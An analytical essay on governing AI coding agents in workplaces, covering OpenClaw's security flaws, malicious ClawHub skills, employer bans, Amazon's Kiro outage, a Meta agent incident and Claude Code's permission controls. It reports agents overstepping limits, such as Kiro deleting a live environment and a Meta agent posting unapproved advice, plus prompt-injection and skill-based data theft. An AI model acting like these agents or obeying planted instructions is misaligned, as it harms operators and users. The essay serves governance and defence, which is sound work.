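OpenAI hired Steinberger in mid-February. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation as an open source project" with OpenAI's support (quoted in Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Steinberger wrote on his blog that he now wanted to build an agent "that even my mum can use", and that this would take much more thought about safety (*OpenClaw and OpenAI*, 2026).

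The foundation is now a US non-profit with full-time staff. In its mid-2026 announcement, OpenClaw said that Steinberger "keeps making the calls", especially the technical ones. He therefore directs the project while working for OpenAI, which is a major donor to the project and makes the rival agent Codex. The foundation says OpenAI has committed to keeping OpenClaw independent.

Weekly npm downloads of OpenClaw peaked above 1.5 million in mid-March and had fallen back to their level before the boom by the end of August, according to Huxiu's Chinese news article *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* (2026). New GitHub stars fell from about 5,900 a day to about 800 a week. The article attributes the decline partly to competitors and partly to Anthropic, which stopped people from using Claude subscriptions with OpenClaw.

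The foundation's announcement reports 4.5 million "new claws" every week, three times the peak in npm downloads. It does not define the term, and the number may include copies from sources other than npm or copies that automatic processes create and delete.

None of these figures separates use at work from use at home. Estimates of how many companies had OpenClaw on their computers come mainly from security firms, which have data only on their own customers and sell products for finding unapproved software. These estimates can show that employees used OpenClaw at some companies, but they aren't a good basis for estimating the percentage of all workplaces where it was used.

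### A personal assistant with an employee's access

Users often send requests to OpenClaw by messaging it from their phones. A program called the gateway, which stays running on the computer, receives the message and sends it to a model together with notes from earlier conversations. The gateway then runs the model's tool calls, like any other harness. The user can choose a model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or another provider, or one that runs on the same computer.

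The notes are ordinary text files that the gateway loads at each start, so a harmful instruction in them can affect the agent long after it was added. Users can also add skills, which are packages of plain-language instructions, often with some code, that give the agent a new ability. Most skills come from ClawHub, the project's public marketplace.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) explains that OpenClaw's usefulness depends on a combination that the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta". The agent can read private data, process material from strangers, such as emails and web pages, and send information out. A model may mistake text in a stranger's email for an instruction from its user. Removing any one of these abilities would greatly reduce the danger, but it would also remove much of the reason to install OpenClaw.

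The default settings suit a hobbyist better than an employer. OpenClaw's current documentation describes the standard installation as an assistant for "one trusted operator", with the sandbox off and commands running on the computer without permission prompts. The version that Li and colleagues examined in March asked for approval of some actions, but they cite a Microsoft assessment which found that most users chose to always allow such actions.

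The design weakens most of the places where an employer would normally notice or limit a tool.

| Control point | What OpenClaw changes | What the employer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The program is free, so nobody has to file a request | Restrict installation on work computers |
| Provider account | The user can switch providers or use a local model | Supply company accounts and monitor those |
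| Device | The agent can run on a home computer and log in to work accounts | Limit which programs and devices can use work accounts |
| Network | Orders can arrive through an ordinary chat app | Look for traffic to model providers on the company network |
| Merge | Reading mail or changing a server involves no merge | Review the code changes that do reach a merge |

Approving OpenClaw is also difficult because the program has changed so quickly. Huxiu counts 106 stable versions in 230 days, about one every two days. GitLab's target for a security review is 4 to 14 days, so two to six newer versions would come out during a review. OpenClaw now offers a slower release channel, which gives reviewers a version that stays current for longer.

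### Warnings, bans and grants

The best-known account of employers' reactions is a February 2026 Wired report, which Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes at length. An anonymous Meta executive said he had warned his team that anyone who put OpenClaw on their usual work laptop could be dismissed. He thought the software was unpredictable and could cause a privacy breach. This was one manager's order to one team, although headlines presented it as a restriction by Meta.

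On January 26, Jason Grad, head of the start-up Massive, sent his 20 employees a late-night warning to keep OpenClaw off company hardware and away from accounts linked to work. Grad said none of them had installed it yet. If so, Massive had no governance lag, because the rule came before the first use. The rule on accounts also made his warning broader than the Meta executive's, and it matters because an agent on a home computer can do a lot of damage with a login to company email.

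At Valere, a software company whose clients include Johns Hopkins University, an employee mentioned OpenClaw on January 29 in an internal chat channel for new technology. The president quickly replied that OpenClaw was strictly banned. Guy Pistone, the chief executive, feared that an agent on a developer's machine could reach the company's cloud services and its clients' credit card information and code.

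A week later, Pistone let the company's research team run OpenClaw on an old computer to look for flaws and possible fixes. The team recommended limiting who could give the agent orders and putting a password on its control panel if it was connected to the internet. It also said that users have to "accept that the bot can be tricked". Pistone gave a team 60 days to find out whether Valere could make OpenClaw safe enough for business, and said the company would give it up if not.

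Valere learned about OpenClaw because an employee brought it up in a channel for such suggestions, so it did not need to search expense claims or network records. The quick ban may have prevented an unsafe installation, but employees might stop making suggestions if each one led to a ban. The controlled test gave them some reason to keep making them.

The United Nations University (UNU) built an isolated version of OpenClaw for its users. UNU's *From Laptop to Organization* describes how people sign in with an organizational account and each get a workspace in a hardened container, a restricted environment separate from their laptop. This lets the university control access through accounts again and keeps the agent away from files and saved logins on the laptop. People can still upload sensitive files to the workspace, so the university also needs rules about data.

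In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state banks received notices restricting OpenClaw, while local governments offered grants to support it. These policies are compatible if the aim is to keep the agent away from sensitive data while encouraging businesses to experiment elsewhere. They may also reflect different priorities, since a local government can gain from new companies while a bank's security staff have to deal with any breach.

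The effect of the notices is hard to judge from the popularity figures. Li and colleagues report that traffic from China rose by 1,436% in a month during the craze and that growth in GitHub stars slowed after March 24. The slowdown came soon after the notices, but such surges usually fade anyway. Most people who starred the project also did not work for a Chinese agency or state bank.

### Exposed installations and published flaws

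The gateway is meant to accept connections only from the computer it runs on. A wrong setting can open it to the internet, and some users opened it deliberately so they could reach their agent from elsewhere. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* reports that early scans found over 900 gateways that anyone could use without logging in. Li and colleagues report that by late March, other scans had found more than 500,000 installations reachable from the internet.

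These scans counted different things, and an installation that can be reached may still require a password. Of the 500,000, researchers rated more than 30,000 as having serious security weaknesses, and more than 15,000, or about 3%, had known flaws that would let an attacker run commands on them. The smaller figures are better measures of immediate danger, but they don't show how many of the machines belonged to employees or held company data. OpenClaw now refuses to open the gateway to other computers unless authentication is turned on.

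Counts of published flaws vary too. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) found 470 security advisories (formal notices of a flaw) between January 31 and April 15, more than six a day. Li and colleagues report more than 100 advisories and more than 10 entries in CVE, the standard public catalog of software flaws, by April. Trackers use different rules for what to include, and a project can publish an advisory for a flaw that has no CVE entry.

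The number of advisories is high partly because OpenClaw received more scrutiny than most weekend projects do. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit, and the last 247 arrived as more researchers joined and the project improved its process for handling reports. Still, some of the flaws were serious for any employer relying on human approval, because the command shown in a permission prompt could differ from the one the program then ran. Even when the project fixes such a flaw, a company's IT department cannot update copies it doesn't know about.

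### Malicious skills on ClawHub

In early 2026, anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub. Attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated the download counts, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Some of these skills installed programs that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Koi Security revealed the campaign in early February, after finding 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 it had checked.

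Other counts followed, several of which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, collect alongside their own.

| Who counted | When | Malicious skills | Skills checked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | Start of February 2026 | 341 | 2,857 | 12% |
| Antiy CERT | By February 5 | At least 1,184 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Snyk | By mid-February | 76 | 3,984, including some from another marketplace | 2% |
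| Koi Security, later figure | After the registry had grown | More than 824 | More than 10,700 | About 8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | April | 627 | 66,157 | 1% |

Antiy and Koi examined different sets of skills, so dividing Antiy's 1,184 malicious skills by Koi's 2,857 skills does not show that 41% of ClawHub was malicious. Antiy traced its 1,184 to twelve publisher accounts, one of which uploaded 677 while the other eleven uploaded 507. The number of malicious skills is therefore a poor guide to how many attackers there were, and an even poorer guide to how many people installed the skills.

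ClawHub's growth explains much of the fall in the percentages. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) estimates that it had 33,399 skills on March 20 and 65,175 on June 22, so the malicious share would have roughly halved even if the number of malicious skills had stayed the same. Removals also lower the percentages, because later counts miss skills the marketplace has already deleted. By July, Zhao and colleagues could still identify only 23 of their 627.

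Researchers also disagree about what counts as malicious. Snyk found at least one security problem in 1,467 of the 3,984 skills it examined, or 37%, but confirmed a harmful payload in only 76. A security problem can be accidental, such as a password that a careless author left in a skill. Koi and Snyk both sell security products and benefit from alarming totals, although Snyk reported both the higher and lower figures in the same study.

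Skills are hard to judge because they mix instructions and code. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a skill for editing presentations told the agent to run a backup script after each edit, and the script sent the file to a stranger's server. Asking for a backup is normal, and many legitimate programs upload files, so a reviewer had to read the instructions and the code together to spot the theft.

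ClawHub scans skills with three kinds of tool, but their results are unreliable because they rarely flag the same skills. Xiong and Zhang compared the results for 61,990 skills that all three had checked. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of the skills, but all three flagged only 446. A company would therefore block 39% of the skills if it acted on any flag, but less than 1% if it required all three. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found a similarly small overlap, with 468 skills flagged by all three.

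To find out which scanner was right, Xiong and Zhang had two people review 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then weighted the findings to represent a pool of 276. The best scanner flagged 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, and the worst flagged 22%. Reviewers also had concerns about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. The pool was small and included only skills whose files had survived unchanged since March, and a reviewer's concern did not mean that a skill was malicious. Even so, the results show that a clean scan cannot replace a company's own review.

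Feedback from other users is little help in judging skills, since about 78% of them had no stars or comments. Independent checks have also become harder because a public archive of skill files that Xiong and Zhang relied on went offline between March and June. A company that wants to permit skills could keep its own short list of reviewed versions, much as some companies run their own package registry.

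### Do bans work?

The argument against bans is that people will use the tool anyway and hide it. Goyal (2026) argues in *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure* that banning unapproved AI increases the security risk. The NCSC's advice against unnecessary lockdowns is based on a milder version of this argument.

Surveys seem to support the critics. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a survey in which two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools. But the survey appears to come from PagerDuty, which sells software to IT teams, and was not about OpenClaw. Opening a chatbot in a browser takes far less effort than installing an agent and connecting it to accounts, so a ban on agents may be easier to enforce.

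Even an accurate survey of secret users cannot show that a ban failed, because it leaves out the people who obeyed. Suppose 300 employees of a firm would use OpenClaw without a ban, and 100 use it secretly after one. The ban has prevented two-thirds of the use, although everyone still using the agent is breaking the rule. Hidden use may be more dangerous, since nobody helps those employees choose safe settings, but here each hidden user would have to be three times as risky as before for the total risk to stay the same.

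The same invented firm could offer an isolated version instead. If that version carries a tenth of the risk and *x* of the 300 employees keep their own copy anyway, the total risk, measured in ordinary users, is

0.1 × (300 − *x*) + *x* = 30 + 0.9*x*

This total is lower than the ban's 100 as long as no more than 77 employees keep their own copy. If 150 keep theirs, the total is 165 and the ban is safer. An approved version may also add risk by attracting people who would never have installed the original. The better policy depends on how many people switch, which a company can learn only by looking for the copies it did not supply.

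The known cases provide some evidence that short bans help. Massive issued its warning before anyone had installed OpenClaw, and Valere's ban gave the company a week to arrange a test on a computer that held little of value. Both accounts come from the companies' own leaders, and neither company published a later check for hidden copies. The Meta executive's threat may have deterred his team from using OpenClaw or led them to hide their use of it.

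In *OpenClaw Enterprise*, a post on the project's own blog, Lin (2026) says that most organizations' IT departments ban such agents by default and that deployment remains limited. Coming from a project that wants companies to use its software, this admission suggests that bans, or the fears behind them, have held back official use. But the post also launches a product meant to solve this problem, gives no figures, and does not address secret use. The fall in downloads is no better evidence that bans reduced use, because Anthropic's restrictions and newer competitors would have reduced downloads even without bans.

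A temporary ban makes sense when a tool is new, has serious unfixed flaws and can reach a company's most sensitive systems, as was true of OpenClaw in January 2026. The case for the ban weakens once a safer version is available, especially if employees have work that the approved tools can't do.

### Versions for business

In March 2026 the chip company Nvidia announced NemoClaw, one of the first business versions of OpenClaw. It installs OpenClaw together with Nvidia's open models and OpenShell, a restricted environment for running agents. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that every company needed "an OpenClaw strategy". Nvidia sells the hardware that runs such systems, so it would benefit if companies followed that advice. OpenClaw names Siemens and the chip-design company Synopsys among the firms building on NemoClaw, but provides no evidence about how secure the results are.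 *Eight Weeks from Side Project to Enterprise Security Problem*, from the University of Texas at Austin, discusses whether organizations, including the university itself, are ready to govern such agents.

Microsoft followed with Scout, a set of always-on agents that use OpenClaw's technology and have their own identities. A separate identity should make it easier to tell an agent's actions from an employee's in the logs, and it lets a company cut off the agent's access without locking out the employee.

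The main project added company controls in OpenClaw 2.0, released on August 31. *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) lists stronger sandboxing, role-based permissions, approval controls and audit records. Colleagues can also open and take over each other's sessions. Franzen concludes that the software increasingly has the security features companies want, but that they are not necessarily on by default.

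These controls have limits that matter to a large employer. OpenClaw treats everyone on one gateway as already trusting each other and recommends a separate gateway for each group that needs real isolation, so a payroll team and an outside contractor should not share one. The built-in audit record lasts 30 days and leaves out the text of prompts, so a company that discovers a problem after two months needs to have exported more detailed logs in advance.

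OpenClaw Enterprise, announced on September 29, is a separate free product that companies run on their own servers. OpenAI started it and donated it to the foundation, which has developed it further with Nvidia and the software company Red Hat. Red Hat also sponsors the foundation to make agents ready for business (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*). Lin described the product as suitable for internal pilots, with version 1.0 due later in the year. Winning over large companies was still a theme of an interview with the foundation's chief architect in late November, on the project's first anniversary (ClawBeat, 2026, *OpenClaw at one*).

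OpenAI already runs OpenClaw agents with full access to its codebases. One of its engineers, quoted by Lin, praised an internal agent that can trace a fault, write a fix, publish it with video evidence and merge it. An agent with permission to merge can add its own changes to the codebase without anyone else's approval, unless the company requires it.

A company that adopts one of these versions still has to deal with the original, which any employee can download for free. OpenClaw includes a command that checks an installation for unsafe settings, but the IT department can run it only on the copies it knows about.

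## Amazon and Meta, where management promoted agents

Employees brought OpenClaw into companies, but at Amazon and Meta, managers set targets for AI use, tracked whether staff met them and supplied agents built in-house. Employees hiding their use of agents can't explain any delay in writing rules at either company, because the people with the authority to write them already knew about the agents.

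### Amazon's target and its own agent

Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked adoption closely, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Telecom Live's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding*. The JetBrains surveys suggest that many of Amazon's developers would have met the target without being told to, so it mattered more to the reluctant ones. Some employees told the Financial Times that they still doubted AI tools were useful for most of their work, given the risk of errors.

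Amazon's management wanted engineers to use the company's own coding agent, Kiro, which it released in July 2025. In October, after a six-month review, Amazon changed its internal guidance on OpenAI's Codex to "Do Not Use", according to The Mainstream (2025). It briefly gave Claude Code the same label, then reversed the decision. In a November memo, Amazon told staff that it would keep supporting the outside tools already in use but did not plan to add more, and asked engineers for feedback to help improve its own products (Reuters, *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors, memo shows*, 2025).

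Outsiders can't tell how much security concerns influenced these decisions. Amazon competes with the companies whose agents it was reviewing, and a rule that directs thousands of engineers to use Kiro also gets the product tested.

Tangermann reports in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* that employees kept asking for the other agents, and Amazon eventually allowed both Codex and Claude. So even at a company where management promoted agents, developers influenced which ones they could use. But these employees asked openly and waited for an answer, unlike developers who install agents without permission.

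### The interruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, an AWS system in parts of mainland China was interrupted for 13 hours. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, linked the interruption to the coding agent Kiro. Engineers had let the agent make some changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

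The newspaper's report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, also explains how the agent could do this. Employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. A change like this normally needs a second person's approval, but the engineers involved did not need it. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorization by default, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

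Amazon published a reply blaming user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can use). It said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with a manual change. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. By comparison, an AWS outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours and took ChatGPT and many other services offline.

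The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two explanations of the December interruption are compatible, since the role made the deletion possible and the agent carried it out. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. But most engineers would presumably hesitate before deleting a live system to fix it, and Amazon did not discuss in its reply why Kiro did so. If agents propose drastic fixes more often than people do, a role that is tolerable for a careful engineer is more dangerous when an agent has it.

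Amazon added several safeguards afterwards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". The review would let a colleague reject a deletion if they had to approve each change. It would help less if they approved only an engineer's request for access, because they would have to decide before anyone knew what the agent was going to do.

In March 2026, Amazon's leaders told a meeting that "gen-AI assisted changes" were disrupting the company's main retail business and would get more oversight, according to Landymore in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. This suggests that the December safeguards either did not cover the retail business or were not enough.

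### How Meta came to measure AI use

Meta set targets for teams as well as individuals. One company-wide goal for late 2025 was for agents to assist with 55% of code changes in its central product teams, and a division that builds AI infrastructure aimed for 50% to 80% AI-assisted coding, according to People Matters. It was unclear whether these targets affected anyone's performance review.

Over the following months, Meta linked AI use to performance reviews more clearly. In November 2025 Janelle Gale, Meta's head of people, announced that the company would consider employees' "AI-driven impact" in reviews from 2026, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025). In January Meta introduced a review system that offered its best performers "upwards of a 200% bonus" (Fortune, 2026). A performance tracking tool, Checkpoint, could track how many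 lines of code a developer had written with AI and some 200 other data points, according to heise online's *Meta ties employee performance to AI usage*.

Meta staff also competed over how many tokens they used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes and that providers charge for. One employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics and took it down in April after data from it leaked. Meta told Fortune that it had not asked the employee to do so. The company had a separate official dashboard for software engineers.

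Gergely Orosz, who writes the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, reports that when Meta confirmed plans to lay off 10% of its staff in spring 2026, engineers also learned that managers would look at token counts in reviews. Some then used AI simply to raise their numbers, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Meta employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. The Information put the workforce at 78,865 at the end of December, so the average was

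60.2 trillion ÷ 30 ÷ 78,865 ≈ 25 million tokens per employee per day

That is far more text than anyone could read, but an agent uses tokens quickly because every step resends the whole conversation. A developer could therefore reach a high count by leaving one agent running for hours on a pointless task. The dashboard showed managers who used AI heavily, but not whether the work was useful or which systems the agents could change.

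Meta's leaders began to retreat within months. In April, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, warned staff against using AI tools for their own sake. In June, Meta told about 6,000 employees that it would limit their token use because it expected the cost to reach billions of dollars in 2026, according to *The State of AI*. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Uber and the telephone company AT&T were also capping staff use by then, and that Amazon had scrapped its own usage leaderboard.

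At the start of September, Meta told its engineers in a memo that it would not use token counts or adoption dashboards to judge their impact. Meta also told them that agents now assisted with 93% of code changes and that adoption was not a goal in itself (龙, *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*).

Meta says its new guidelines only clarified existing practice. Its spokesperson said the company had always judged people by their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in reviews, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*. Some employees disagreed. The guidelines also removed "usage of AI" as a criterion, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing had changed.

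Meta still encourages heavy use in other ways. According to Gizmodo, around the time Meta dropped the incentives, it was urging but not requiring staff to try Hatch, an unreleased agent that uses more tokens than ordinary coding tools.

### Bad advice on an internal forum

In March 2026 a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyze it. The agent was similar to OpenClaw, which a Meta executive had recently told his team to keep off their work laptops. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, as The Information first reported from internal messages and an incident report.

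The answer was partly wrong. The employee who had asked the question followed the advice, which gave unauthorized engineers access to sensitive company and user data for about two hours. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled". Its spokesperson held the employee who followed the advice responsible, since the employee knew from a notice under the post that it came from a bot. The spokesperson said, "The agent took no action aside from providing a response to a question." The employee would have avoided the problem by knowing more or doing further checks.

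This account plays down the agent's part. The agent acted when it published a post without instruction, giving colleagues advice that the engineer had not had a chance to check. Still, it did not change anyone's access to data. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* says Meta's incident report also listed other causes but does not name them, so the bad advice may have exposed an existing weakness. A source quoted in the article said there was no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access.

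Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, said in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent had not needed privileged access to cause a breach: "It just needed a human to trust its ...". A chatbot without tools could have given the same bad advice, but its answer would have gone to the engineer who requested it, who could have corrected or discarded it.

### Would approval have prevented either incident?

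Five controls might have made a difference. The assessments below are judgments based on the published accounts.

| Control | Amazon, December 2025 | Meta, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing approval | No, because Amazon makes Kiro | No, because Meta built the agent |
| Security review of the agent | Probably not, because Kiro asks for authorization by default | Only if reviewers had checked whether it could post by itself |
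| Narrower access | Yes, if the role could not delete the environment | Yes, if one employee could not open the data to others |
| Second reviewer | Probably, if a colleague saw the deletion before it ran | Probably, if a colleague checked the change that exposed the data |
| Test environment | Perhaps, if the agent had to try its fix on a copy first | Perhaps, if someone checked who could see the test data |

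Narrower access is the most dependable of these safeguards because it works even when nobody is paying attention. At Amazon, the deletion would have failed. At Meta, requiring the agent to get permission before posting would have let the engineer see the answer first, but the engineer might also have missed the mistake. Limiting the employee's ability to expose data would have worked regardless of where the bad advice came from.

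Test environments provide less protection than they seem to. An agent can harmlessly delete and rebuild a test copy, and an engineer who sees the test succeed might then let it do the same to the live system. The engineer has to notice that the fix involves a deletion and understand that customers will lose the service during the rebuild.

Second reviewers are effective only if they have time to review. Suppose ten engineers each make five changes a week, and each change takes half an hour to check. The team then spends 25 hours a week on reviews. If agents triple the number of changes, reviews take 75 hours, about the full working week of two engineers. A company that rewards people for producing more code with AI has to make time for the extra reviews or accept quicker ones.

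Orosz reports that in the spring of 2026, many changes at Meta had no human input, because one AI system wrote them and another reviewed them. He connects this to an incident at the end of May, when attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to send a verification code to an email address they controlled. He says that the faulty change looked like one that only AI had reviewed, and that the team responsible for security had lost about half its staff to layoffs and reassignments. His explanation comes from unnamed people inside Meta, and Meta had not published its own by the time he wrote. If his explanation is right, Meta's AI review was fast enough to keep up with the agents but missed a basic security flaw.

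### Governance lag when leaders want speed

In the earlier cases, much of the lag came from managers not knowing about a tool. Amazon's managers knew about Kiro, and the company already had the right rule, which normally required a second person to approve a change of this kind. But the rule did not apply to the engineers who used Kiro that day. Amazon closed the gap only after the interruption, five months after Kiro's release. The actual governance lag may have been longer or shorter, because Amazon has not said when its engineers first used Kiro on live systems or what other limits they worked under.

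A target for AI use may lengthen this kind of lag. Managers can see the number of users rise within weeks, but they can't see the danger of a badly configured role until something breaks. An engineer who stops to narrow an agent's permissions also loses time without raising measured usage. However, there is no proof that the targets caused either company's incident, and the published accounts do not say that the engineers involved were trying to meet one.

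Management responded faster to cost. Meta went from rewarding AI use to planning limits on it in about half a year, much as managers in the 1980s took notice of end-user computing because of its bills. But a token budget does little for security, because it only limits how much work an agent does, and an agent can delete a production system with very few tokens.

Managers at other companies have also pressed employees to use AI. *‘I’m not going to force you’* (Munis, 2026) reports that the language-learning company Duolingo announced in April 2025 that it would consider AI use in performance reviews, then dropped the idea within a year. Like Amazon and Meta, Duolingo is a technology company, so these cases don't show how often managers at a hospital or an insurer push staff to use agents.

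Amazon and Meta are also unusual because they build AI systems, want them to succeed, and can afford large security teams. Reporters follow them closely, so an interruption to a cost-reporting tool became international news, while a small firm could lose a database to an agent without anyone outside hearing of it. Nobody has published how many tasks the agents at either company completed safely, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from the two incidents.

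The finding that purchasing approval would not have helped is also limited, because both companies had built their own agents and had no outside supplier to reject. A firm that buys its agent could make the purchase conditional on separate accounts, permission prompts that users can't switch off and logs the firm can keep. It would still have to decide what each agent may change, as Capital One had to do with its rented cloud servers.

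## Limits set by the companies that make the agents

Amazon and Meta built their own agents, so they could change how those agents worked. Most employers can change only the settings a provider offers, and the provider's defaults also apply to developers whose employers don't know they use the tool.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode, in which a second model reviews most actions. The announcement described the existing default, which asked before every file edit and shell command, as "purposefully conservative". On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Developers who had chosen another default could keep it, and administrators at larger companies got more time to review the change.

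### One command in Claude Code

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to clean up a test system, and the model proposes the command `terraform destroy`. Terraform is a program that creates and deletes cloud resources such as servers and databases, and this command deletes everything it manages for the project. Claude Code has a built-in list of harmless commands, such as listing a folder, that it normally runs without asking for permission. `terraform destroy` is not on that list, so Anthropic's documentation implies the following checks.

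1. **Deny rules.** If the employer, the team or the developer has forbidden the command, the harness refuses to run it.
2. **Ask rules.** If a rule requires confirmation, the harness shows a permission prompt, even in auto mode.
3. **Allow rules.** If somebody has approved this exact command in advance, it runs without a prompt.
4. **Permission mode.** If no rule matches, the mode decides. Manual mode shows a prompt. In auto mode the second model reviews the command, and it blocks `terraform destroy` by default unless the developer has specifically asked for that deletion. A third mode, which bypasses permissions, runs the command at once.
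5. **Prompt.** The developer can approve the command or reject it. The prompt may also offer to stop asking about similar commands, which saves an allow rule for future sessions in the same code repository.

When auto mode blocks an action, the model receives the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the harness goes back to prompting the developer for approval.

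Anthropic lists five sources of settings, from highest priority to lowest: the employer's managed settings, options the developer types when starting the program, the developer's settings for one project, settings the project's team shares, and the developer's general settings. Normally a higher-priority setting replaces a lower one. Permission rules are an exception, because a deny rule at any level overrides an allow rule at any other. Developers can therefore be stricter than their employer but not more permissive.

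An employer can also make Claude Code ignore every permission rule except the employer's, and can turn off auto mode and bypass mode. OpenAI's Codex has a comparable file for employers, requirements.toml, according to PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins*.

These rules help prevent mistakes, but Anthropic warns that they match the text of a command and aren't a security boundary around a program. A sandbox or a policy in the company's cloud account is more dependable.

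### Why a private account escapes the employer's settings

An employer can deliver its settings through the company's Claude account or place them on the laptop. Anthropic explains that with the first method, a session receives the settings of the organization that owns its login. A developer who signs in with a private subscription therefore doesn't receive the settings sent through the employer's account.

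Some official use also falls outside a company's rules. Access keys from Anthropic's developer console belong to a different organization from the customer's Team or Enterprise account, so an automatic job that uses one of those keys could run without the rules set in that account.

Settings on the laptop apply whichever account the developer uses. They can also restrict sign-in to a particular organization's accounts, which prevents developers from using private subscriptions on that machine.

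| How the developer works | Which of the employer's Claude Code settings apply |
|---|---|
| Company laptop, company login | Account settings; by default, Claude Code then ignores most laptop settings |
| Company laptop, private login | Laptop settings |
| Home computer, company login | Account settings |
| Home computer, private login | None |
| Company laptop, another company's agent | None |

Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* makes the last row explicit: the settings bind Claude Code only.

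Anthropic calls settings delivered through the account "a client-side control, not a security boundary", and recommends laptop settings for stronger enforcement. Laptop settings work best if the company manages the laptop centrally and the developer doesn't have administrator rights on it, which is hard to impose on programmers.

### How experienced users supervise Claude Code

A provider can observe how developers use these settings directly, without relying on survey answers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzed millions of interactions from Claude Code and the company's public API. At that time, Claude Code still asked for approval by default.

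People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The analysis covered people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the publication date, February 18, was an unusually heavy user, averaging almost five a day. Some of them may have wanted less supervision from the start, so the figures don't show that an ordinary developer's habits would change as much.

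Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic attributes the difference to people no longer approving each step and instead watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

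The reasons for interrupting only partly support that explanation. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing information or a correction, 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. None of the common reasons was specifically to prevent damage, though some corrections may have prevented it. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more guidance.

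Close supervision is easy during a typical turn, which lasted about 45 seconds, but much harder during the longest ones. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls made through its public interface, about half of them for software engineering. It judged 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, to be irreversible. Around 80% of the calls appeared to come from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

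The provider's logs have other gaps:

- They cover only Anthropic's models, and a developer may use several agents.
- Outside Claude Code, Anthropic can't reliably connect separate requests into one session, so it sees single actions without the work around them.
- It can't always tell a real action from a test, or see whether a customer's employee checks the result later.
- To protect privacy, a model classifies the conversations and the researchers can't inspect the underlying data themselves.

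The study also doesn't report whether an employer had approved the agent. Anthropic could know that an account belongs to a company plan, but it can't tell from a private subscription whose code the developer is working on.

### Do permission prompts work?

Anthropic published more detailed figures in August, when it argued for the new default. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that bypasses permissions. In June, half of active command-line users had written their own allow rule for shell commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

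Most commands are harmless, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, but not what for. Approving the command had no effect.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught six commands that auto mode missed, which means that neither caught the remaining 110:

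1,053 − (937 + 6) = 110

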